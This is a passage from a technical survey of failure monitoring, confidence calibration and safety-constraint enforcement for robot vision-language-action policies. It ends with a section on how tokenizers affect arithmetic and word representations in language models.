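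Entropy from 32 samples worked well for X-VLA and poorly for π0.5, though both use the same output type. Part of the gap could come from different failure rates, because this measure tends to rise when failures are common.

### Warnings that come in time

An alarm is of little use after the robot has dropped a glass, but in SAFE's tests an earlier alarm does not raise the AUC. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a detection only if it comes by the moment the failure becomes apparent. Gemini, an AI model, labeled these moments from video.

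The VLA-TuG detector uses activations from the vision-language backbone. Its training data excludes everything after the failure, so that it learns what precedes a failure rather than what the scene looks like afterward.

The table gives the share of failures detected in time on unseen tasks, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A detector that assigned each episode a random score at the start would get 20%. STAC uses several samples to compare the distributions of successive chunks. LIBERO-X is a larger collection of simulated tasks.

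| Test | ActProbe | STAC | SAFE | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, π0.5 | 26.7% | 36.4% | 39.9% | 47.9% |
| LIBERO-Long, GR00T N1.7 | 30.1% | 17.5% | 51.2% | 47.4% |
| LIBERO-X, skills absent from training | 13.6% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| real arm | not tested | not tested | 25.1% | 25.8% |

Detectors that use hidden activations did best in all these settings, but on the real arm they were only slightly better than random scores. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) also monitors internal action embeddings, on the assumption that they contain signs of failure that the actions and images don't show.

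### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold. Conformal prediction sets one that limits false alarms, using successful rollouts that the detector didn't train on. In its simplest form, it records the highest score in each of $M$ rollouts, sorts these values from lowest to highest, and uses the one at position $\lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept.

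With 19 successful rollouts and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 18th lowest value. If the next successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. Only the top two places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

SAFE uses a threshold that changes during the episode, $\delta_t=\mu_t+h_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful rollouts at time $t$ and $h_t$ is a margin. The margin is wide enough that the score of a new successful rollout stays below the threshold for the whole episode with probability $1-\alpha$.

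This guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, so even a detector that output random numbers could satisfy it. The guarantee also assumes that the new rollout resembles the calibration rollouts, which may not be true of a new task. On unseen tasks, SAFE's false-alarm rate was close to the target for OpenVLA and in SimplerEnv, but above it in the other three tests.

Podolinsky and colleagues set the threshold with failed rollouts as well as successful ones. They look for one that satisfies

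$$\Pr\big(\text{false-alarm rate}\le\alpha\ \text{ and }\ \text{early-detection rate}\ge\beta\big)\ge 0.9 ,$$

and the method returns no threshold if none qualifies. On LIBERO-X, it returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. In the other runs, both limits held on familiar tasks every time. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of them. A simpler conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks and at most 21% on unseen ones.

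That comparison favors the new method, because it can leave out difficult runs while the simpler method has to return a threshold for all 14. The simpler method's guarantee also limits false alarms only on average over possible calibration sets, so it can hold even when many individual runs exceed the target. Still, an operator would rather learn before deployment that a monitor can't meet the requirements.

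### Why accuracy depends on how often the policy fails

A success probe predicts from a policy's activations whether the robot will complete the task. Its accuracy can be high just because failures are rare. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 95.4% of Grant and colleagues' unmodified LIBERO episodes, so a probe that always predicted success would be 95.4% accurate without ever giving a warning. A probe with 96.4% accuracy would make only about a fifth fewer errors than one that always predicted success. For GR00T N1.5, which succeeded in 83.9% of episodes, a probe with the same accuracy would make over three quarters fewer errors than one that always predicted success. An AUC of 0.97 is easier to compare across policies because it doesn't depend on the share of episodes that fail.

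The failure rate $f$ also determines what an alarm means. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{f\,\mathrm{TPR}}{f\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-f)\,\mathrm{FPR}} ,$$

where TPR is the share of failures that trigger an alarm and FPR is the share of successes that do. Take a monitor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. If the policy fails half the time, 90% of alarms are correct. If it fails 4.6% of the time, like OpenVLA-OFT, only 30% are. The monitor is 90% accurate in both cases, which is *less* than the useless probe scores on OpenVLA-OFT. A monitor tested on a policy that often fails may therefore interrupt a good policy far too often.

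### Calibrated confidence

A robot could also report how likely it is to succeed. Its confidence is calibrated if it succeeds in 80% of the episodes for which it reports 80%. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this for four token policies on LIBERO. For OpenVLA, they average the probability of the chosen token over the seven coordinates:

$$c_t=\frac17\sum_{d=1}^{7}\max_k p_{t,k}^{(d)} .$$

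They then sort episodes into groups of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{success rate}_b-\text{mean confidence}_b\big| ,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ episodes. Suppose a policy reports 90% in half its episodes and succeeds in 80% of those, and reports 60% in the rest and succeeds in 60%. The error is $0.5\times0.10+0.5\times0=0.05$.

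OpenVLA and MolmoAct, whose tokens each stand for one coordinate, tended to be better calibrated on tasks where they succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA, which use learned or compressed action tokens, showed no clear pattern. Zollo and Zemel suggest that compression may weaken the link between token probability and success, but the four policies also differ in architecture and training.

Confidence with a low calibration error can still be poor at detecting failures. A policy with a 70% success rate that reported 70% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence couldn't distinguish failures from successes. This helps explain how token probabilities can track success in this study but do little better than chance for OpenVLA in SAFE's tests, which measure whether failures get higher scores than successes.

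Confidence was a less reliable sign of failure before the first action than about halfway through an episode, when the gap in confidence between successful and failed episodes was usually largest. The gap narrowed again near the end. A policy can assign high probability to its next movement even after it has knocked over a bottle and can no longer complete the task, because the token probability refers only to that movement.

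Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%, while the robot still acted on the original wording. Confidence was too high for some action coordinates and too low for others, so the paper also proposes correcting each coordinate's confidence separately before averaging across coordinates.

### Explaining an alarm

An operator may respond differently to a missed grasp than to a robot that has stopped moving. VLA-TuG predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, its balanced accuracy was up to 79% higher, in relative terms, than that of always predicting the most common kind, but it was only 8% higher on an unseen real task. In demonstrations, the researchers paused the policy after an alarm, moved the gripper or camera toward the target, and let the policy continue. They didn't measure how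 often this prevents failure.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* builds its monitor from SAE features with names such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". For each feature, the monitor tracks whether it is active, how long it has been active recently and how often it switches on and off. A linear model adds these measurements into a failure score, so an operator can see how much each feature contributed. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" isn't, the alarm indicates that the policy has decided to close the gripper too early.

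The named features detected failures about as well as the full activations. On π0.5 in simulation, their AUC was 0.991 with false alarms in 3% of successful runs, compared with 0.988 and 6% for the full activations. On OpenVLA, their AUC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 across suites. These numbers aren't comparable with SAFE's, because the tests used easier suites and mostly new starting positions for familiar tasks.

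On a real arm, the AUC for detecting π0.5's failures fell to 0.70 for a stove task and 0.60 for stacking cups, and the uncertainty ranges included chance. A person stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, so only 9–14% of its frames showed the failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA in simulation. The explanations were weaker than the alarms. A language model turned the features into a short diagnosis, but it named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

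### Does a written subtask determine the action?

Some policies write a short plan before they act, such as "now I need to pick up the soup". An operator can read the plan without a probe or a dictionary of features, and could stop the robot if the plan is wrong. The plan is useful for monitoring only if the robot then follows it.

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 to alternate between writing such plans and generating actions with its continuous head. On tasks from the training data, the plans were correct 100% of the time, and most failures came from actions that didn't carry them out, so an operator who read only the text would have missed those failures. In one example, the plan named the soup, but the gripper picked up the cream cheese.

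Their remedy is to sample several action sequences, simulate each one, and have a vision-language model pick the one that best matches the plan. This improved task success by 8% on familiar tasks and did up to 15% better than earlier methods on new combinations of skills. The method requires a way to predict what the actions will do, and the researchers used copies of the simulator for this.

*OneTwoVLA* (2025) reports closer agreement between text and movement. When its policy wrote the wrong location for an ingredient, the robot reached there, and when the policy named the wrong object, the robot moved to that object. But this doesn't prove that the text caused the movement, because the same misreading of the image could have caused both.

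*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. Testing for faithfulness requires changing the reasoning and checking whether the action changes to match. If someone changes the written decision from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car's planned path must turn right, even though the camera image still suggests going straight.

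The study also compared a driving policy before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. Reinforcement learning often improved the planned path even when an annotator judged that the text had stayed the same or become worse, so at least some of the improvement didn't depend on better text. The text could still influence the path in other ways.

Training can make a policy's text match its actions more closely. Foutter and colleagues reward a driving policy when its scene description, reasons, decision and path are consistent with one another. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) rewards robot actions that match the movement described in the text. Either method could make the text a better predictor of the action. But as Foutter and colleagues point out, a policy could produce consistent text and still compute the action in a way the text doesn't describe. The text and action might then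 stop matching in an unfamiliar situation, when the operator most needs a warning.

Wulff and Cangelosi found that changing a person's instruction affects π0.5's predicted actions, but a policy may use its own text differently. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk tested this more directly in G0.5 by changing what the policy itself had written, and the reach seldom switched to the other arm.

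## Enforcing safety constraints on discrete and continuous actions

A monitor can warn that a robot may fail, but keeping a gripper away from a glass requires a program that checks each action and changes unsafe ones before the robot moves. The program can remove forbidden tokens when actions are discrete. When they are continuous, it can replace an action with the nearest permitted one or push it toward safety while the policy is still generating it. A hard constraint rules out every action that the program predicts will break a rule, while a soft penalty only makes such actions less likely.

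### Writing the rule as a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for rules about how measured quantities change over time. The rule that a gripper must always stay at least a distance $d$ from an obstacle at $o$ is

$$\varphi=\mathbf G_{[0,T]}\big(\|p_t-o\|\ge d\big),$$

where $p_t$ is the gripper's position at step $t$ and $\mathbf G$ means "at every step in the interval". Replacing $\mathbf G$ with $\mathbf F$, "at some step", gives rules with deadlines, such as reaching a charger within 60 steps. A third operator, $\mathbf U$, means "until", as in staying out of one room until the robot has visited another.

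STL also measures how far a path is from breaking a rule. For this rule, the measure, called robustness, is the smallest margin along the path:

$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le T}\big(\|p_t-o\|-d\big).$$

A gripper that must stay at least 4 cm away but comes as close as 3 cm has a robustness of −1 cm. A hard constraint depends only on the sign of this number, while a soft penalty can also depend on its size.

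### Masking forbidden tokens

Suppose the gripper is 6 cm from the center of a glass and must stay at least 4 cm from it. A token policy has four options:

| Movement | Probability | Distance afterward | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm forward | 70% | 3.0 cm | 0% |
| 3 cm left | 15% | 6.7 cm | 50% |
| 3 cm right | 10% | 6.7 cm | 33% |
| stay | 5% | 6.0 cm | 17% |

Masking sets the forbidden option's score to $-\infty$, which gives it a probability of zero. The remaining probabilities keep their ratios and again add up to one. If $S$ is the set of permitted actions,

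$$p'(a)=\frac{p(a)}{\sum_{b\in S}p(b)}\ \text{ for } a\in S,\qquad p'(a)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) applied masking to three policies that search simulated houses for objects. These policies choose from a short list of movements, such as moving forward or turning. SafeDec uses a simple motion model to predict where each movement would take the robot, and masks the movements that would violate the formula.

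The researchers also tested a soft version, which computes the robustness $r_i$ of each predicted path and adds a bonus to the action's score $z_i$:

$$\tilde z_i=z_i+\beta\,e^{\alpha r_i}.$$

The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how strongly the bonus favors safe actions. Because the bonus is always positive, an unsafe action becomes less likely only when safer actions receive a larger bonus.

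The table shows results for a rule against entering certain regions. Each cell gives the violation rate, then task success, over 200 episodes. The "default movement" method replaces a forbidden action with a fixed one, such as turning in place.

| Method | SPOC | Flare | PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| no constraint | 28.0% / 82.5% | 24.5% / 82.0% | 23.0% / 82.5% |
| default movement | 0% / 72.0% | 0% / 78.5% | 0% / 75.5% |
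| masking | 0% / 72.5% | 0% / 81.0% | 0% / 78.5% |
| soft bonus | 7.0% / 76.0% | 17.0% / 82.5% | 12.5% / 83.5% |

Masking had higher task success than the default movement for all three policies, under this rule and two others, by 0.5 to 5 points. Each difference alone is within the noise, but masking was ahead in all nine comparisons, so using the policy's own preferences among the permitted actions seems to help.

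The guarantee depends on an accurate motion model and on knowing the robot's position and the forbidden regions. Adding random errors of about 1 cm and 1° per step reduced compliance slightly.

A formula can also miss part of what people care about. On a benchmark that counts harm involving fragile and dangerous objects, masking cut one policy's safety cost from 0.205 to 0.015 and lowered its success rate from 86.5% to 82.0%. For another policy, Flare, the safety cost fell only from 0.192 to 0.115. Either the formulas left out some of the harm that the benchmark counts, or the motion model mispredicted some movements.

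### When every remaining option is forbidden

SafeDec predicts only one step ahead, which is not far enough for rules with deadlines. Suppose a robot has two steps to leave a zone whose edge is 5 cm away, and each step covers at most 3 cm. A first step of 1 cm breaks no rule, but it leaves 4 cm for the second step, so masking would then remove every option. To avoid this, the program would have to forbid the 1 cm step at the start.

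In *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, Yüksel and Aksaray (2026) add this look-ahead with a backup policy trained only to satisfy the formula. For each candidate action, the program simulates taking it and then following the backup policy until the deadline. It keeps the candidates whose simulated paths satisfy the formula and renormalizes their probabilities. Of all distributions that exclude the other actions, the result is the closest to the original in KL divergence.

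If the backup policy can satisfy the formula from the current state, its next action passes the check. Any other action that passes also leads to a state from which the backup policy can satisfy the formula, so the robot always has an action that passes. The proof assumes that the motion model is exact and that the backup policy can satisfy the formula from the starting position. The program also needs a map of the house and the location of every region in the formula.

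In the main test, a robot had to find a laptop while following a rule to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. The robot broke this rule in all 200 runs of each policy when it was not enforced, and in none when it was. The table shows how often the robot found the laptop.

| Method | SPOC | PoliFormer | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| no constraint | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
| look-ahead, first backup policy | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
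| look-ahead, second backup policy | 59.0% | 85.0% | 95.5% |

The choice of backup policy matters because the program forbids any action that this policy can't recover from, even if a better controller could. All these runs took place in one simulated house, for which the researchers could supply an accurate map.

A robot can also obey every rule and still be unable to finish its task. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, argue that the program should also consider how likely the policy is to finish safely after each action. In its simplest form, their ideal rule is

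$$q(a)\;\propto\;p(a)\,\Pr(\text{safe completion}\mid a).$$

Suppose a policy gives two permitted movements probabilities of 70% and 30%, and finishes safely 10% of the time after the first and 80% of the time after the second. Multiplying each movement's probability by its chance of a safe finish gives weights of 0.07 and 0.24, so the second movement should have a probability of 77%. Masking would leave it at 30%, because both movements are permitted. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) uses a similar weighting when a language model writes a plan for a robot. The calculation is easier for text because adding a word to a plan has a known result, while the outcome of a movement depends on the scene.

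Estimating the probability of safe completion for every movement would take too many simulations. Nguyen and colleagues' method therefore intervenes only at signs of trouble, such as a repeated failed movement, and evaluates alternatives partly from recent outcomes. The method does not guarantee safety, but in six simulated settings it lowered the safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% and kept task success within 2.5 points of the unmodified policy's.

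A soft decoder modeled on SafeDec's reduced the cost by 36% to 88% in the same settings, but it also lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 20.3 points. Its episodes were 4 to 38 steps shorter on average, so part of the reduction in cost may be because the policy had less time to hit something. A violation rate is hard to interpret without the success rate and episode length.

### Rules that involve several tokens

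In the navigation policies, each token is a complete movement. OpenVLA uses seven tokens for one movement, and a rule may depend on several of them. Suppose the gripper must not move faster than 10 cm/s. If the program masks each coordinate separately, allowing values from −10 to 10 cm/s, the gripper can move forward and sideways at 10 cm/s each at the same time, for a total speed of 14.1 cm/s.

The program could limit each of the three coordinates to $10/\sqrt3\approx5.8$ cm/s. This would keep the total speed within the limit, but the gripper could no longer move straight ahead at 10 cm/s. Masking each coordinate separately always permits a box of velocities, which must fit inside the ball of velocities that the speed limit permits. Even the largest such box leaves out 63% of the ball.

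A policy that picks its tokens in order allows a better solution. Once it has picked $v_x$, the next mask can permit only $|v_y|\le\sqrt{100-v_x^2}$, and the third can permit only what remains of the allowed speed. A value near zero is always available, so the policy never runs out of permitted values. But the first coordinate can use up most of the allowed speed. If the policy wants to move at 8 cm/s both forward and sideways, the masks leave the first value at 8 and cut the second to 6, which changes the direction. Projection would reduce both to 7.07 and keep the direction.

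If a token head outputs the probabilities for all tokens in one pass, the program can still update the mask for each token based on earlier picks, but the head can't adjust its probabilities for later tokens to reflect those picks.

With FAST tokens, the program may have to decode the whole chunk before it can check whether the movement is safe. In the earlier four-step example, the coefficients 9 and −5 produced sideways commands of 0.12, 0.31, 0.59 and 0.78. If the limit is 0.7, the last command exceeds it. But adding a third coefficient of −2 would change the commands to 0.02, 0.41, 0.69 and 0.68, all within the limit. A mask that forbade −5 would therefore exclude a safe chunk.

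The program could calculate the range over which the remaining coefficients might change each command, but this range would be wide early in the sequence. It is simpler to decode the finished chunk, check it, and then reject it or correct the commands. Once the chunk is decoded, the program can treat the commands like those from a continuous policy.

Masking works better for rules about the token sequence itself. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies*, use it to ensure that π0-FAST's sequences decode to the right number of coefficients within a time budget. They first compute a table in which $T[i,c]$ is true if at most $i$ more tokens can supply exactly $c$ coefficients:

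$$T[i,c]=T[i-1,c]\ \lor\ \bigvee_{v}T[i-1,\,c-C_v],$$

where $C_v$ is the number of coefficients in token $v$. Suppose the policy still needs eight coefficients, has time for three tokens, and no token covers more than five. After two tokens of one coefficient each, the last token would have to cover six. The table shows this in advance, so the mask removes the second short token.

This guarantees that a chunk arrives on time, but not that it is safe. It also avoids the unchecked fallback in π0-FAST, which by default outputs actions computed from dataset statistics when decoding fails, regardless of what is in front of the robot.

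Allowing only token sequences that occurred in training does not guarantee safety, because a familiar sequence can be dangerous in a new scene. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) reports that this restriction also increased the error of the predicted actions in 64 of 66 combinations of tokenizer and task and made no difference in the other two.

### Projection and control barrier functions

A program can constrain a continuous policy by projection, which replaces the proposed action with the nearest permitted one:

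$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{u\in S}\|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 .$$

In the glass example, a continuous policy proposes moving 3 cm forward, and projection shortens this to 2 cm. If the policy proposes the same movement again, the gripper stops, because any further step toward the glass would break the rule. Masking left the token policy with its other options, two of which led sideways. Projection instead picks the allowed action closest to the unsafe proposal, so the robot can get stuck. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025), which adds safety constraints to flow-matching planners, therefore also reports how often the planner gets trapped.

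A control barrier function makes the robot slow down before it reaches the limit. Let $h$ be the remaining margin, which is positive when the robot is safe. In discrete time, each step must satisfy

$$h_{t+1}\ge(1-\gamma)\,h_t,\qquad 0<\gamma\le 1 .$$

The gripper in the example has a margin of 2 cm. With $\gamma=0.5$, the next margin must be at least 1 cm, so the gripper may advance 1 cm, then 0.5 cm, and so on. If the robot starts with a positive margin and every step satisfies the condition, the margin never becomes negative. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the plain rule, under which the gripper can advance the full 2 cm at once.

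*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) adds such a filter, called AEGIS, to π0.5. A vision-language model identifies the most dangerous obstacle from the instruction and an image of the scene. A detector locates this object in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape. AEGIS then encloses the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids and finds the command closest to π0.5's that keeps them apart. This last step takes about 0.4 milliseconds.

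The researchers tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, with 1,600 episodes in each setting.

| Commands | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, AEGIS | Success, no filter | Success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| position only | 81.3% | 22.1% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| position and rotation | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Success rose partly because the unfiltered policy often knocked over obstacles, which then hid the object needed for the task. But on multistep tasks with position and rotation, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues explain that avoiding an obstacle can leave the arm in a position that was rare in the policy's training data.

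The gripper provably never hits the obstacle if the two ellipsoids completely enclose the real objects. The collision rates show how often the assumptions fail in practice. The vision-language model can name the wrong object, or the detector can get an object's position wrong. The program also discards the 20% of the obstacle's measured points farthest from its center to remove noise, which can make the ellipsoid too small. Other parts of the arm can also collide because the filter covers only the gripper.

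### Correcting a chunk while the policy generates it

AEGIS changes an action only after π0.5 has finished its chunk. In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026), English, Zheng and Ewetz correct the draft after every denoising step. They add up the draft's commands to predict the gripper's next ten positions, then look for the smallest correction $\delta$ that satisfies the barrier condition at all of them:

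$$\min_\delta\|\delta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad B_j(a+\delta)\ge(1-\gamma)\,B_{j-1}(a+\delta),\quad j=1,\dots,10 .$$

Here $B_j$ is the margin after $j$ actions. The network refines the corrected draft at the next step, so it can adapt the rest of the movement to an early detour. Because the program also checks the draft after the last denoising step, the network can't undo the final correction.

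On SafeLIBERO, this method had collisions in 17.2% of episodes and succeeded in 81.6%. English and colleagues compare this with AEGIS's position-only results of 22.1% collisions and 68.1% success, but their program receives the obstacle's position from the simulator, while AEGIS has to find it with cameras. Hu and colleagues also stopped most AEGIS episodes after 300 steps, whereas episodes of one task with that limit lasted 484 steps on average in English and colleagues' study. The extra time may have helped the robot finish. Because of these differences, the comparison can't establish how much of the improvement comes from correcting the draft during generation.

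Perception can't explain the remaining collisions, but the program's simplifications might. It represents the gripper as an ellipsoid and obstacles as spheres, ignores the rest of the arm, and assumes that the gripper moves exactly as commanded. The optimizer may also fail to find a valid correction.

Executing a whole chunk without feedback also lets small errors add up. English and colleagues use a safety margin of 1 cm and execute ten actions before predicting again. If each movement misses by 1 mm in the same direction, the total error equals the margin by the tenth action. AEGIS checks every action against the gripper's current position, so these errors don't build up unnoticed, but it can't anticipate a collision several steps away. A token policy that executes a chunk without feedback can also accumulate errors, even if the program masked every predicted violation.

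### Soft penalties from temporal logic

The robustness of an STL formula can also serve as a guidance score. In *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026) train a separate model to predict the states that a draft action sequence would lead to. They compute the robustness of the predicted path and push the draft along the robustness gradient at each denoising step with strength $\lambda$, much as DynaGuide does with its own score.

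In the glass example, the gradient points directly away from the glass. With $\lambda=0.6$, a single push shortens the 3 cm movement to 2.4 cm, which still leaves the gripper 0.4 cm too close. With $\lambda=2$, it shortens the movement to 1 cm, which is shorter than necessary. The method does not check whether the final action satisfies the rule.

In a simulated task, a robot had to carry a can without tilting it more than 5°. The method reduced violations from 84% to 4% of 50 rollouts, and every rollout still completed the task. Picking the best of several unguided samples lowered violations only to 82%. With two violations in 50 rollouts, the method's true violation rate could be as high as about 14%, and these results come from only one task.

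In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead trained π0.5 to take an STL formula as an input alongside the instruction. They first trained it on demonstrations that satisfied various formulas, then on pairs of flights in which only one satisfied the formula. In a drone simulator, compliance rose by 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points, and success at the original task fell by at most 1.8 points. The benefit extended to formulas not in the training data. This too is a soft constraint, since the policy can still choose an action that breaks the formula.

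### One rule for both output types

No published experiment appears to enforce the same rule on a token VLA and a continuous VLA. SafeDec's 0% violation rate and AEGIS's 22% provide little evidence about the effect of output type because the tasks differed. SafeDec's robots moved across a floor and the researchers supplied the forbidden regions, while AEGIS had to locate objects around a moving arm. The AEGIS study also tested OpenVLA-OFT, but only without the filter, so it doesn't compare regression with flow matching under the same constraint either.

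The closest comparison uses much smaller systems. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) tested masking, projection and replacement, which swaps an unsafe action for one verified as safe, on agents that balanced a pendulum or stabilized a small drone. All three hard constraints prevented violations, and replacement performed best on average. But these agents trained with the constraint in place and could adapt to it, whereas VLAs usually train without one.

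Krasowski and colleagues also extend masking to continuous actions. For example, if only values between −0.2 and 0.6 are safe, a program could rescale the agent's whole output range to that interval. An agent can learn to account for this rescaling during training, but in an already trained VLA, it would also change actions that were already safe.

A safety filter that acts on the final command doesn't depend on how the policy produced that command. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) proposes such a filter for any robot policy. The filter requires the robot's current state, a motion model in which the command has a linear effect, and an exact formula for the constraint. Under these assumptions, token and continuous policies would have the same safety guarantee, but they might differ in how well they complete the task after the filter corrects a command.

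Researchers could test this with Yi and colleagues' discrete and continuous flow heads, giving both the same obstacle positions and final filter and comparing their success rates. They could then add masking during generation to the discrete head, and apply English and colleagues' corrections to the continuous one. If violations stayed equally rare, any further change in each head's success rate would measure the benefit of applying the constraint earlier.

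## Tokenizers and constrained output in language models

Masking tokens during generation is routine for language models because other programs often have to parse their output. Researchers have therefore studied the side effects of masking more closely in language models than in robotics. The effect of output units is also easier to isolate in language models, because the same text can be split into tokens in many ways and experimenters can sometimes change the split without retraining the model.

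### Adding numbers in groups of three digits

The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, compared this with grouping from the right. The table shows one addition problem with its numbers grouped both ways.

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
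| from the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

When digits are grouped from the right, each group in the sum depends only on the two groups above it and a carry, but when they are grouped from the left, the group 315 in the sum depends on digits from two groups in each number.

Adding commas to the numbers forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right, because it always separates commas from digits. On 90 addition problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as hash marks, worked about as well, so the benefit didn't come from commas being familiar. Nor did it come from having extra tokens, since separating groups from the left didn't help.

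Most of the errors occurred when the sum had more digits than either number, as in the table. GPT-3.5 answered only 8.25% of these problems correctly. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The consistent error at the same token boundary suggests that the cause is how numbers are split into tokens rather than general difficulty with arithmetic.

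*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed the remaining doubt about separators by leaving the text unchanged and changing only how the digits were grouped into tokens. On 1,000 problems with ten-digit numbers, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% without changing its weights. Some newer models, including the one in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), have this grouping built in, while others, such as the Qwen models, use one token per digit.

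Correlations across many tokenizers are harder to interpret. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) trained language models that differed only in their tokenizer. Models whose tokenizers better aligned digits with groups counted from the right scored lower on a grammar test (rank correlation −0.51). Digit alignment is unlikely to explain this. Five tokenizers built with the same algorithm happened to combine poor digit alignment with some of the highest grammar scores.

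### Reading and editing digits inside one token

Llama 3 8B has a token for every number up to 999, so it outputs an answer such as 578 as a single token. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) nevertheless changed one digit of such an answer at a time. They looked for feed-forward neurons whose activations depended on the digits in one place, such as the units. When they copied the units neurons' activations from the run for 261 + 512 = 773 into the run for 347 + 231 = 578, the model answered 573.

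Over 200 pairs of additions, this edit produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were between 15% and 33.5%. These rates used the best of several thresholds for choosing neurons, and the groups were large, so the edits were far from minimal. The main tests also avoided sums with carries. Still, an experimenter can edit something smaller than the output token. Similar groups exist in Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit per token, so the tokenizer doesn't fully determine how a model organizes a calculation.

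The tokenizer affects when a monitor can read the answer. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) trained linear probes on models' activations as they began to write a three-digit sum. In Llama 3, which writes the whole sum as one token, the probes recovered all three digits. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit at a time, they recovered the first digit reliably but the last with less than 24% accuracy.

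These two models seem to use only the next digit to predict a carry. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the sum depends on whether the units produce a carry. The models often get such cases wrong. A monitor that reads their activations before the first digit can't check a number that the model hasn't computed yet. But single-digit tokens let an operator step in after each digit.

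The best position to probe may be a separator rather than a digit. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small multiplication model that writes a space before each digit of the answer. The model encodes the carry at the space, where it also predicts the next digit.

### Words made of several tokens

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. Anyone who wants to read or edit the concept of "northeastern" in the model has to know where the model combines these tokens.

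In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes to recover nearby tokens from the activations at each position. At the last token of a word or name, the probes' accuracy fell quickly in the early layers, both for the earlier tokens and for the current one. They suggest that the model overwrites the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word.

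Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the activation at a word's last token represents the whole word. They inserted that activation into a prompt that asked Llama 2 7B to repeat the word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the complete word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's activation worked, so a probe or edit at the last token may miss some concepts.

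Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the assembly more precisely by splitting words that normally have their own token. Llama 2 7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but "error" badly from "err" and "or". The researchers copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Across 6,409 such pairs, copying this one activation moved the later representation 53% of the way to the copied word. The layer's feed-forward part then combines that signal with the last piece.

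For a two-piece word in a model like Llama 2, a probe or steering vector should therefore go at the last piece, after the first few layers. Averaging over all the pieces would mix the assembled word with its fragments. An edit to the first piece has to come earlier, because information from it has usually reached the last piece by the third layer. For six-piece words, this takes until about layer 6. All twelve models in the study showed the same two stages, but those with learned absolute position encodings took 5 to 10 layers.

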